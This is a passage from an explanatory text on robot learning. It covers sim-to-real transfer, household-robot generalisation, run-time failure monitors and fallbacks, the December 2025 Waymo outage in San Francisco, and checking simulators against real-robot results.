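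The team instead adds torques from neural networks with random weights. At the start of each attempt, the software draws a new network, which turns the robot's current state into extra joint torques of up to 50 N·m. The policy learns to walk despite the torques from many different networks, none of which is trained to imitate the real robot. Half of the simulated robots train without these torques so that the policy also learns a normal gait.

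Cha and colleagues compared this method with standard randomisation and with a simpler method that adds random forces unrelated to the robot's state. They trained controllers for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg, and then tested them in a second simulator. The target speed was 0.8 m/s, and the average speeds were:

| Simulated test | Standard randomisation | Random forces | Random networks |
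|---|---|---|---|
| Normal joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Maximum joint damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Springs added to the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

None of the controllers had trained with springs. With standard randomisation, two of the three training runs produced a controller that collapsed completely in this test. On the real robot, all three methods worked about equally well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, however, every controller trained with standard randomisation fell, while every controller trained with random networks got across.

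The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the team trained the competing controllers itself and its standard controller reached only about half the target speed even with normal joints. Even with the random networks, the springs cut the robot's speed by more than half. But the tests show that a controller can work on an ordinary floor and fail on a mat because of an effect that nobody varied in training.

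### Estimating conditions from recent motion

A policy that reacts only to its latest sensor readings has to be cautious enough to work in all the conditions the robot might face. A robot that can tell which conditions it is in can be less cautious. *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (2021) introduced a way for a legged robot to infer its current conditions from its own recent motion.

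The training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the software knows the environment's parameters e, such as the robot's load and the ground's friction. One network compresses them into a short list of numbers z, and the policy learns to walk with z as an extra input. The real robot has no way to read e, so in the second stage another network, the *adaptation module* φ, learns to estimate z from the last k states x and actions a:

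ẑ_t = φ(x_(t−k), …, x_(t−1), a_(t−k), …, a_(t−1))

Training minimizes the squared error ‖ẑ_t − z_t‖². On the real robot, the policy receives the estimate ẑ_t instead of z_t.

The estimate works because the same command moves the robot differently in different conditions. If a leg bends more than usual under a normal command, the robot may be carrying a load. If both explanations call for the same action, the module doesn't have to estimate the mass and the friction separately, the way an engineer with the cart would.

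*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) uses a history of about two seconds. The researchers let the simulated robot walk using the module's estimates, which are random at first, and then train the module on the resulting motions. Like DAgger, this trains the module on situations that its own errors cause.

The adaptation module can respond to a condition only after the robot has encountered it. In *RMA*, the policy produced an action 100 times a second, but the module ran only 10 times a second because the onboard computer was slow. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, the robot covers 10 cm between estimates and may have slipped before the next one. A robot that stands still gets almost no information about how slippery the floor is. The module has also trained only on effects in the simulator, so an effect the simulator leaves out, such as springs in the joints, could lead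 to a wrong estimate.

### Cancelling a gust with feedback

A controller can also reject a disturbance without identifying its cause. Suppose a steady wind pushes a hovering 1 kg drone sideways with a force of 2 N, and the drone's controller pulls it back with 4 N for every metre of displacement. The drone settles half a metre from its target position, where the two forces balance.

A *disturbance observer* removes most of this error by estimating the wind force from the drone's motion. It repeats these steps, here 100 times a second:

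1. Read the sideways acceleration a from the motion sensor.
2. Multiply it by the drone's mass m to get the total sideways force.
3. Subtract the force u that the controller commanded, which leaves d = m·a − u.
4. Smooth the result to reduce sensor noise, for instance by moving the previous estimate 20% of the way towards the new value of d.
5. Subtract the smoothed estimate from the controller's next command.

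When the wind starts, the controller is commanding no sideways force and the drone accelerates at 2 m/s², so d is 1 × 2 − 0 = 2 N. The smoothed estimate is 0.4 N after one step, 0.72 N after two and about 1.8 N after ten steps, which take a tenth of a second. The drone then leans into the wind, producing a force that nearly cancels the wind's, and drifts back to its intended position.

A disturbance observer treats every mismatch between its model and the real motion as an outside force. If a drone modelled as 1 kg carries a 0.5 kg parcel that the model leaves out, a command of 3 N accelerates it at only 2 m/s². The observer computes 1 × 2 − 3 = −1 N and adds 1 N of thrust, as if the drone were flying into a headwind. Here the extra force helps because the heavier drone needs it. Smoothing the estimate less lets it follow gusts faster but passes more sensor noise to the motors, and delays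 can turn the corrections into oscillations. If the wind pushes harder than the motors can, even an accurate estimate won't keep the drone on course.

*Robust control* provides guarantees about such systems, but only for disturbances up to a stated size. Suppose a controller removes 20% of the drone's position error at each step, while gusts add at most w_max. If e_k is the error after k steps,

|e_k| ≤ 0.8^k · |e_0| + w_max / (1 − 0.8)

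The initial error e_0 fades, leaving a bound of five times the largest push. If gusts add at most 2 cm per step, the drone eventually stays within 10 cm of its path, which is safe in a passage with 15 cm of clearance on each side. If gusts over a harbour add up to 4 cm per step, the bound rises to 20 cm. The drone might still get through, but the original guarantee no longer applies.

Such a guarantee covers every sequence of gusts within the limit, including untested ones. Domain randomisation does not guarantee this, even within its training range. But engineers have to set the limit, and if they base it on wind measured over a calm suburb, the guarantee may not cover the gusts at a windier site.

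### Legged robots on natural ground and racing drones

In *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal on simulated rigid ground. The controller used no camera and relied on a history of readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, which were all absent from the simulator. The team also used the controller on two robots in four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition and reported no failures.

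This seems to contradict the TOCABI result, in which a single soft mat made the robot fall. ANYmal's reactions to slipping and tripping on hard ground may have carried over to mud, and a four-legged robot has more time to recover than a two-legged one. Leaving an effect out of the simulator therefore makes failure more likely, but not certain.

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues added sensors that measure the ground ahead and trained the controller to rely on them less when their readings seemed wrong. On a mountain path in Switzerland, ANYmal climbed 120 metres in 31 minutes without falling, four minutes less than the recommended time for human hikers. Both controllers follow commands for speed and direction, so these results test walking but not the choice of a route. A single hike is also weak evidence of how often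 the robot would fall in hundreds of hikes.

Cha and colleagues' test is more recent and compares methods directly, but their mat was only two metres long. The American company Figure reports much longer operation. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid's movement controller trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments with extensive randomisation. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Helix 02 ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours. But Helix 02 relied on data from the places where it would work, so the run tested endurance more than transfer to a new site.

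*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known result for drones. Its drone, Swift, trained in a simulator that included learned corrections for its motion and for errors in its vision-based position estimates, then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The races took place on an indoor course that both Swift and the pilots had prepared for. Swift had not learned to recover from a crash, and the researchers warned that its vision could fail if the surroundings looked different from those in training.

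In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots, including former world champions, in a competition in Abu Dhabi. According to the university, it reached almost 96 km/h and navigated with a single forward-facing camera. This test was stronger than Swift's in one respect because the Delft team raced at an outside organiser's event, not on its own course. The race was still indoors on a marked track, so neither result shows how a racing drone would handle strong wind or an unknown route.

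### More homes in the training data

Simulation is less helpful for household tasks, which involve cloth, clutter and many kinds of contact, but it can still supplement a small real data set. *Physical AI* cites a study of robots pushing objects in which adding simulated data made success two to seven times as high when real data were scarce. The gains levelled off unless the researchers also collected more real data.

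*π0.5* (2025) tested how much the variety of real data matters for Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model of the same name. Researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version used the same number of distinct training samples, to separate the effect of variety from that of amount. The researchers then tested the versions in mock homes that were not in the training data, where robots had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed.

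Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104, the model performed almost as well as a control version that had trained in the test homes. The homes' unfamiliarity therefore probably caused little of the remaining failure on these tasks, though the small gap doesn't show that the robot was reliable.

The 104 locations were not enough on their own. Models without the other data sources did much worse, even when they had trained in the test homes. In a separate test, the robot had to pick up an object that someone named and put it in the right place. Physical Intelligence gives these results for models that lacked one source:

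| Training data | Chose the named object, familiar kinds | Placed it correctly, familiar kinds | Chose the named object, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| No web images and text | 86% | 82% | 80% |
| No data from laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| No data from stationary robots in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% |

Web data made almost no difference with familiar kinds of objects but helped with unfamiliar ones, probably because the web contains pictures and names of many things the robots had never handled. The full model scored higher with unfamiliar kinds than with familiar ones, so the two sets of objects may not have been equally hard.

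The researchers also tested π0.5 in three real homes, with ten trials per task, and it performed about as well as in the mock homes. They scored progress through the steps of a task, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The robot's remaining problems included unfamiliar drawer handles and spills that its own arm hid from view. It also sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

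### Robots in unfamiliar homes in 2026

Physical Intelligence's next major model, π0.7, can combine skills from different tasks. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model used new kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a type of robot for which the training data contained no folding. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in using an air fryer in 5% of attempts without instructions on how to proceed and 95% with human guidance. The higher figure doesn't measure independent operation, because the person giving guidance does part of the work. Exame also notes that the company's claims are hard for outsiders to check because there is no standard benchmark.

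In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other developers. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service through which customers upload data from their own robots and adapt a model to their application. The company says its models greatly reduce the data and effort this takes. The offer suggests that customers still benefit from training a model on their own tasks, even if it can handle some new tasks without that training.

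The largest recent test in unfamiliar homes comes from Figure. In September 2026, the company announced that a humanoid running its new model, Helix 2.5, had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Infobae, Figure had collected no data in these homes and used one fixed version of the model for each task. None of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the data used to teach the tasks. The robot had to complete the whole task within a time limit, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure.

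Figure's model succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), Alexander Levi reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. Figure had first trained the model on a large collection of videos of people's everyday activities. An otherwise identical model without this pretraining succeeded in about 9% of attempts (Levi gives 8.3%), which is good evidence that the videos helped.

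Figure's 56% isn't directly comparable to π0.5's scores, because Figure gave no credit for partial success. A robot that puts away each toy correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, will clear a room with 14 toys in about 56% of attempts. Under π0.5's scoring, which gives partial credit, the same robot would score about 96%.

Neither of Figure's two models had trained in the test homes, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 183 failures came from the unfamiliar surroundings rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Figure also reported the results itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they had not been independently peer reviewed. The article adds that a household robot would also have to work safely around children, pets, stairs and hot appliances.

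## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation and falling back safely

No training method yet prevents failures like those of Figure's humanoid in unfamiliar homes. A robot does less damage if it stops, backs up or asks a person for help as soon as an attempt starts to go wrong. Engineers therefore add a *run-time monitor*, which repeats three steps throughout an attempt:

1. Compute a score s_t from the latest sensor readings, the policy's planned actions or its internal calculations. A higher score means less familiar conditions or a likelier failure.
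2. Compare the score with a threshold η_t.
3. If s_t is above η_t, switch to a *fallback*, a simpler behaviour such as stopping.

### What the score measures

Many scores measure how far the current input is from the training data. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers called features, and similar scenes usually get similar features. The monitor stores the features from training and measures how far the current features are from them. *Mahalanobis distance* also accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If one feature typically varies by 10 units and another by 1, a change of 5 units is ordinary in the first and very unusual in the second.

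An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure, so its distance from familiar data can be a misleading warning sign. *SAFE* (2025) compared many scores by their *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one. Guessing gives 50%. On one set of simulated tasks, a score based on Mahalanobis distance reached 88% for tasks the monitor had seen before but 53% for a new task.

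Other monitors measure disagreement. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks' outputs tend to match where the data determined the answer and differ elsewhere, but running them all takes a lot of computation. A method that needs less computation samples several possible actions from one policy and measures their spread. If half the sampled movements take a gripper to the left of a cup and half to the right, the spread may reflect uncertainty, or both ways may work. This method misses errors that the policy makes the same way every time.

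Monitors can also check whether successive plans agree. In *FailureSpot* (2026), the model π0 plans 50 actions, carries out five and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap by 45 actions. Large differences between the overlapping parts suggest erratic behaviour. The method STAC measures these differences by sampling many plans, which is slow. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), STAC took 1.45 seconds per check with 256 samples, long enough for a drone flying at 10 m/s to travel 14.5 metres. The paper's own distance-based score took about 0.04 seconds. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a distance score with a consistency check and saves time by comparing only the plans the policy has already made.

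None of these scores is well suited to a scene that combines familiar parts in an unusual way, such as a construction worker holding a stop sign. A language model might flag the combination as odd, but only if the description it receives mentions the worker, and large models are slow. Xu and colleagues left out STAC's vision-language component to keep their comparison close to real time. They also mention earlier work that speeds up the check by training a fast classifier on a language model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text.

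*SAFE* uses both successful and failed attempts to train a small network that outputs a failure score from the internal features of a vision-language-action model. The network can work on new tasks because failed attempts at different tasks produced similar features. The check adds less than a millisecond.

### Setting the threshold from past attempts

*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from the scores of past successes. Suppose engineers record 99 successful attempts and note the highest score in each. They want at most 5% of successful attempts to set off an alarm, so they use the 95th-smallest of these scores as the threshold. If the next success is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and setting off an alarm.

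In general, for n past successes and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest value, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a 5% limit, engineers need at least 19 successes, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

Scores often rise at difficult moments such as a grasp, even when all goes well. *SAFE* and Xu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes during the attempt:

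η_t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful attempts at time t, and h_t is an allowance the engineers derive from how far individual successes exceed that average.

The 5% limit applies only to false alarms in successful attempts and doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures. A monitor that assigned scores at random would meet the limit but catch only about 5% of failures.

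The limit also assumes that the old attempts and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the results. This assumption holds if the same policy runs under the same mix of conditions, but it fails under distribution shift, because the new attempt then tends to stand out from the old ones. If glare at a new site raises every score, far more than 5% of successful attempts will land in the top five places. The guarantee is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when the robot most needs a monitor.

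Xu and colleagues saw this on a real two-armed robot. They set thresholds from successful attempts under familiar conditions, then changed the conditions. For a towel-folding task, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. For a task that involved wiping up a spill, they gave the robot a green towel after training it with white and grey ones. Most scoring methods got worse, and some flagged nearly every attempt, including the successes. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable, because the successes were often slow and jerky. Thresholds set from successes in the new conditions worked better, but a robot that has just arrived somewhere has no successes there to use. In simulation, the old thresholds still worked well after the team moved a camera by 10 cm.

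A shift can also make a monitor miss failures. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the *SAFE* method on a real robot running π0, with new tasks, clutter and different lighting. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.41. An alarm in every attempt would have scored 0.73, because more than half the attempts failed, but a robot with such a monitor would never finish a task. When the team used deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions to train the monitor and set its threshold, the score rose to 0.54, still below the constant alarm. With the related model π0-FAST, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the constant alarm's 0.77. The monitor's scores are averages over nine threshold settings, so one well-chosen setting might do better.

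### The cost of frequent checks

A low false-alarm rate per check can still make a robot useless. A monitor that checks once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour, and if each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the robot makes

3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6 needless stops an hour

If the checks are independent, fewer than 3% of hours pass without a needless stop. To reduce needless stops to one in 100 hours, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to one in 360,000 checks.

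In practice, successive checks are seldom independent. If the robot checks once per second, ten seconds of glare may cause ten false alarms in a row but only one stop. Engineers can require three consecutive alarms before the robot reacts. This removes nearly all false alarms from random noise but few of those from glare, and it delays a justified stop by two seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 20 metres.

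Conformal limits on false alarms usually apply to a whole attempt at a task, so a robot that completes 60 tasks an hour with a 5% limit would still stop needlessly about three times an hour.

### Detection rates and warning times

Xu and colleagues report that monitors trained only on successes reach a *balanced accuracy* of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the monitor flags and the share of successes that it does not flag. The figures use the best-performing score in each test, so an engineer who has to choose one score beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

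Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 attempts, and a monitor flags 76% of failures and raises no alarm in 76% of successes. On average, it flags 7.6 of the 10 failures but also 21.6 of the 90 successes, so about three in four alarms are false. With the same monitor, that proportion is even higher for a policy that fails less often.

*SAFE* reached an average ROC-AUC of 78% on new simulated tasks, compared with 74% for the best competing score. Its results ranged from 73% to 85% depending on the policy and the set of tasks. These percentages measure how well the scores rank attempts across all possible thresholds, not the share of failures caught.

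It is hard to tell from published warning times whether a robot could have prevented the damage. *SAFE* gives the time of each alarm as a fraction of the attempt and compares it with the moment when a person judged that the failure had begun. Some alarms may come before that moment. Xu and colleagues measured time from the start of the attempt. With their better scores, the alarm came, on average, before a successful attempt would have ended, while STAC's alarms nearly always came later. But an alarm 12 seconds into a 20-second task is two seconds late if the robot dropped a glass after 10 seconds. In several of Xu and colleagues' examples, the score jumped as the object slipped from the gripper, which is early enough to stop the next movement but not to save the object.

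### Run-time assurance

Unlike a learned monitor, *run-time assurance* can guarantee that it will catch some dangerous failures in time, if engineers know certain facts about the robot. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally drives the robot. Engineers have proved that a simple backup controller keeps the robot safe if it takes over in a defined set of states. A switch activates the backup before the robot can leave that set, so engineers don't need to prove anything about the neural network.

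Consider a warehouse cart approaching a shelf, with a simple controller that only brakes. The switch has to act while the distance to the shelf is still at least

d = v (t_check + t_delay) + v² / (2b) + e

Here v is the cart's top speed, t_check the time between checks, t_delay the delay before the brakes respond, b the weakest braking the engineers expect, and e the largest error in the measured distance. At 2 m/s, with checks every 0.1 s, a delay of 0.2 s, braking of 2 m/s² and an error of 0.1 m, the distance is 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.7 m.

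The proof depends on these numbers. If a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s², the cart needs 2.7 m to stop. A cart that switches at 1.7 m can then hit the shelf at about 1.3 m/s, even if its distance measurement is exact. A verified controller can therefore fail under distribution shift too, just as a robust controller loses its guarantee when gusts are stronger than assumed. Engineers could assume the floor is wet everywhere, but the cart would then brake needlessly in narrow aisles.

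The switch also works only if it receives information about the danger in time. Uber's car in Tempe detected the emergency too late to stop, so even a perfect braking controller could only have slowed it down. For many household tasks, nobody can write down the set of safe states, so engineers have to rely on learned monitors. For example, no simple formula predicts when a towel is about to fold badly.

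### When the fallback is wrong for the situation

The safe fallback depends on the robot and its situation. A cart can stand still for hours, but a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, and a drone has to keep flying until it can land. After the Cruise crash in 2023, the car should have stayed where it was, but a car that stops on a railway crossing should move on.

A robot may need to know what has gone wrong to choose the right fallback, but current monitors are poor at identifying the type of failure in new tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a monitor could do this when it raised its first alarm. On a real robot, three versions of the monitor were right 54% to 57% of the time for familiar tasks, but only 13% to 22% for new ones, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

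Some fallbacks also rely on people and equipment outside the robot, and the event that triggers the fallback may overload them.

### The San Francisco power failure of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant for confirmation and waits for the answer before going. Waymo introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

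Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., at first without notable problems at dark traffic lights. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers came late, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Such a system can fail quickly when requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. Cars hardly wait at 15 requests a minute, but at 30 the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last faces a 15-minute wait. The queue stops growing only when so many cars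 are waiting that few remain to send new requests.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. It says more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars, since 829 cars made the 1,593 stops.

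The longer stops disrupted emergency services and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews at two fires. Stationary cars also held up public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

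Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while city records list at least four. SFMTA says the city's counts are probably too low because its staff put emergency work before record-keeping. It also says it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it has per remote operator. Waymo's percentage of stops that ended without retrieval doesn't rule out serious harm, because a single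 car in the wrong place can hold up an ambulance.

### Safe stops for one car and for a fleet

Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car at a dark intersection, because other drivers can usually get past and an assistant answers promptly. When many cars waited at once, other drivers often could not get past and assistants were slow to answer.

Suppose each of 800 cars spends 0.1% of its time waiting for help. On average, 0.8 cars are waiting at any moment. If the cars stop independently of each other, the chance that ten or more are waiting at once is less than one in 50 million. A power failure can make hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, so their stops are no longer independent and this calculation doesn't apply. Safety tests of one car at a time would miss this problem.

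The outage also made recovery harder. Waymo had started calling cars back to its depots at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. Roads were congested, and the hotline could not keep up with calls. Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars themselves and called the event an "operational management failure".

Waymo's fallback for the fleet was to suspend service, which took time. It let passengers finish their trips, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Like the warehouse cart, a fleet has to begin stopping early enough to finish safely.

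Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which acts as a run-time monitor for the whole fleet. The company can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request human confirmation less often. Fewer cars will then wait in intersections, but more will cross them without a human check. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants corrected the cars' decisions.

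Experts and city officials want requirements beyond these repairs. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same article, Koopman says regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. SFMTA asks for emergency plans that companies test with city agencies and expand as their fleets grow.

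Robotaxis can still block one another even if they handle dark traffic lights better. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noted that some robotaxis had blocked others during the outage. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. On July 4, 2026, a line of Waymo cars stood behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie then called for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events.

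In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm, but only after several cars had got stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Later that month, it paused service before the Thanksgiving storms, which left time to get the cars off the streets.

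## Predicting field performance from simulated tests

The San Francisco power failure exposed a weakness in Waymo's fleet while its cars were delaying ambulances. Engineers would rather find such weaknesses in simulation, where a crash harms nobody and thousands of trials can run overnight. Because they are using the simulator to measure performance, they have to check its results against real robots.

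Whether a simulated test predicts field performance well enough depends on how the prediction will be used. A buyer who needs a robot that succeeds 80% of the time needs an accurate success rate. A developer choosing between two versions of a policy only needs to know which is better, and whoever defines the operating domain needs to know under which conditions the policy fails. A simulator can be good at one of these and poor at the others. For example, a simulator that overestimates every policy's success rate by the same amount still ranks the policies correctly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on learned simulators, makes nearly the same distinction between success prediction, ranking and "risk profile".

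### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually run several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then compare the success rates. The most common measure is the *Pearson correlation*, r. If each policy is plotted as a point, with its real success rate on one axis and its simulated rate on the other, r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. The line can have any upward slope, so r can be 1 even if every simulated rate differs from the real one.

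*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) to measure ranking errors. Each policy's maximum violation is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. The MMRV is the average of these maximums over all policies. It is 0 if the simulator ranks every policy correctly, and it stays small if the simulator misranks only policies with similar real success rates.

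Here are three policies in two imaginary simulators:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Average error | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 90% | 60% | 30% | | | |
| Simulator 1 | 45% | 30% | 15% | 30 points | 1.00 | 0 |
| Simulator 2 | 85% | 35% | 40% | 13 points | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Simulator 1 halves every success rate but scores perfectly on both measures. A buyer who relied on it would reject policy A, even though A is good enough in reality. Simulator 2 is closer to the real rates on average, but it ranks C above B when B's real success rate is 30 points higher. Its MMRV is therefore 0.20, the average of 0.30 for B, 0.30 for C and 0 for A.

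The correlation also depends heavily on which policies the researchers include. Suppose four policies succeed in 80%, 82%, 84% and 86% of real attempts, and a simulator predicts 84%, 80%, 86% and 82%. Then r is 0. If the researchers add a fifth policy that never succeeds in either setting, r rises to 0.996, though the simulator is still useless for choosing among the four good ones.

Testing only a few policies also gives weak evidence, because a simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six. *H2RBench* (2026) compares four methods on each task and pools all 16 combinations of method and task, on the grounds that rankings within a single task are too unstable. But pooling mixes differences between policies with differences between tasks. Suppose policy A really succeeds in 90% of attempts at an easy task and 20% at a hard one, policy B succeeds in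 80% and 10%, and the simulator swaps their rates on both tasks. The pooled correlation between real and simulated rates is 0.96, even though the simulator ranks the worse policy first on both tasks.

### Three simulators checked against real robots

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for testing policies trained on data from real robots. They fitted the simulated arm's control settings to recorded movements, placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated scene, and copied the textures of real objects onto simulated ones. They compared six policies on three tasks with a Google robot, using 75 real trials per policy for picking up a can, 60 for moving one object near another, and 54 for opening and closing drawers.

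Averaged over the three tasks, r was 0.92 and the MMRV was 0.056. Ranking the policies by how closely they reproduced recorded actions worked much worse, with an r of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. One of the six policies came from the very beginning of training, which probably raised the correlation. The simulated success rates were less accurate than the ranking, but the team had not aimed to match the real rates, only to rank the policies correctly. In a separate test with three policies on the drawer tasks, simulated and real rates still differed by 13.6 points with all the visual corrections applied.

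SIMPLER also predicted fairly well which conditions cause trouble. In real tests of two versions of the policy RT-1, tables in new solid colours lowered success by 4% on average and patterned tables by 25%. The simulated drops were 2% and 24%. Li and colleagues then used the simulator to predict the effect of changing the robot arm's appearance before testing it on a real arm. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base succeeded in 0% or 29.3% of attempts depending on the arm's surface, while another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. When the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X. A prediction made in advance is stronger evidence than a match found afterwards, but SIMPLER's tasks involve mostly rigid objects, which are the easiest to simulate.

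Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, tested sensitivity to conditions more systematically. They ran three vision-language-action models on seven tasks in a scene the models had not trained on, under five kinds of perturbation, with nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials. They scored progress through each task instead of only success. They report that simulated and real scores were strongly correlated, both overall and under each perturbation, and close to equal, so the simulator seems to get the scores roughly right as well as their order.

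The paper also reports a p-value below 0.001, which means that a correlation this strong would rarely arise if there were no real relation. But if each of 800 pairs counts as a separate data point, even a correlation as weak as 0.12 would give a p-value that low.

The *REALM* team then ran about 4,000 simulated trials per model with 15 kinds of perturbation. Across the models, replacing the target object with an unfamiliar one had the largest effect, followed by moving the object, while blur and contrast had the smallest. The real trials covered only visual changes and changes that require different movements, so they did not test *REALM*'s finding that reworded instructions also cause large performance losses.

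X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a different kind of check, which compares one policy's simulated and real results on eight tasks. The correlation was 0.74 for success and 0.84 for progress. With only one policy, this shows whether the simulator can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, not good policies from bad ones. On the five easier tasks alone, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.99, but the policy did badly in simulation on the three tasks that required precision. It put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. In simulation, a badly placed pair could end up with its legs folded, which the policy had never encountered and couldn't handle.

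A robot can behave differently in simulation and in reality even when its success rates are similar. The same policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. In the company's example, the real robot picked up the spoon on its first try, while the simulated one needed about ten tries. The company saw such repeated attempts in nearly every simulated run. A stricter time limit would have turned many of these simulated successes into failures. The simulated arm followed commands to within millimetres of the real one, so accurate arm movement alone did not make the results match.

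X Square Robot also uses X2Real to rank four policies. The best succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under conditions like those in training and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones. These policies were trained on simulated demonstrations, while the policy in the eight-task check was trained only on real data. The check is therefore weak evidence that the ranking would be the same on real robots.

### Testing policies inside learned video models

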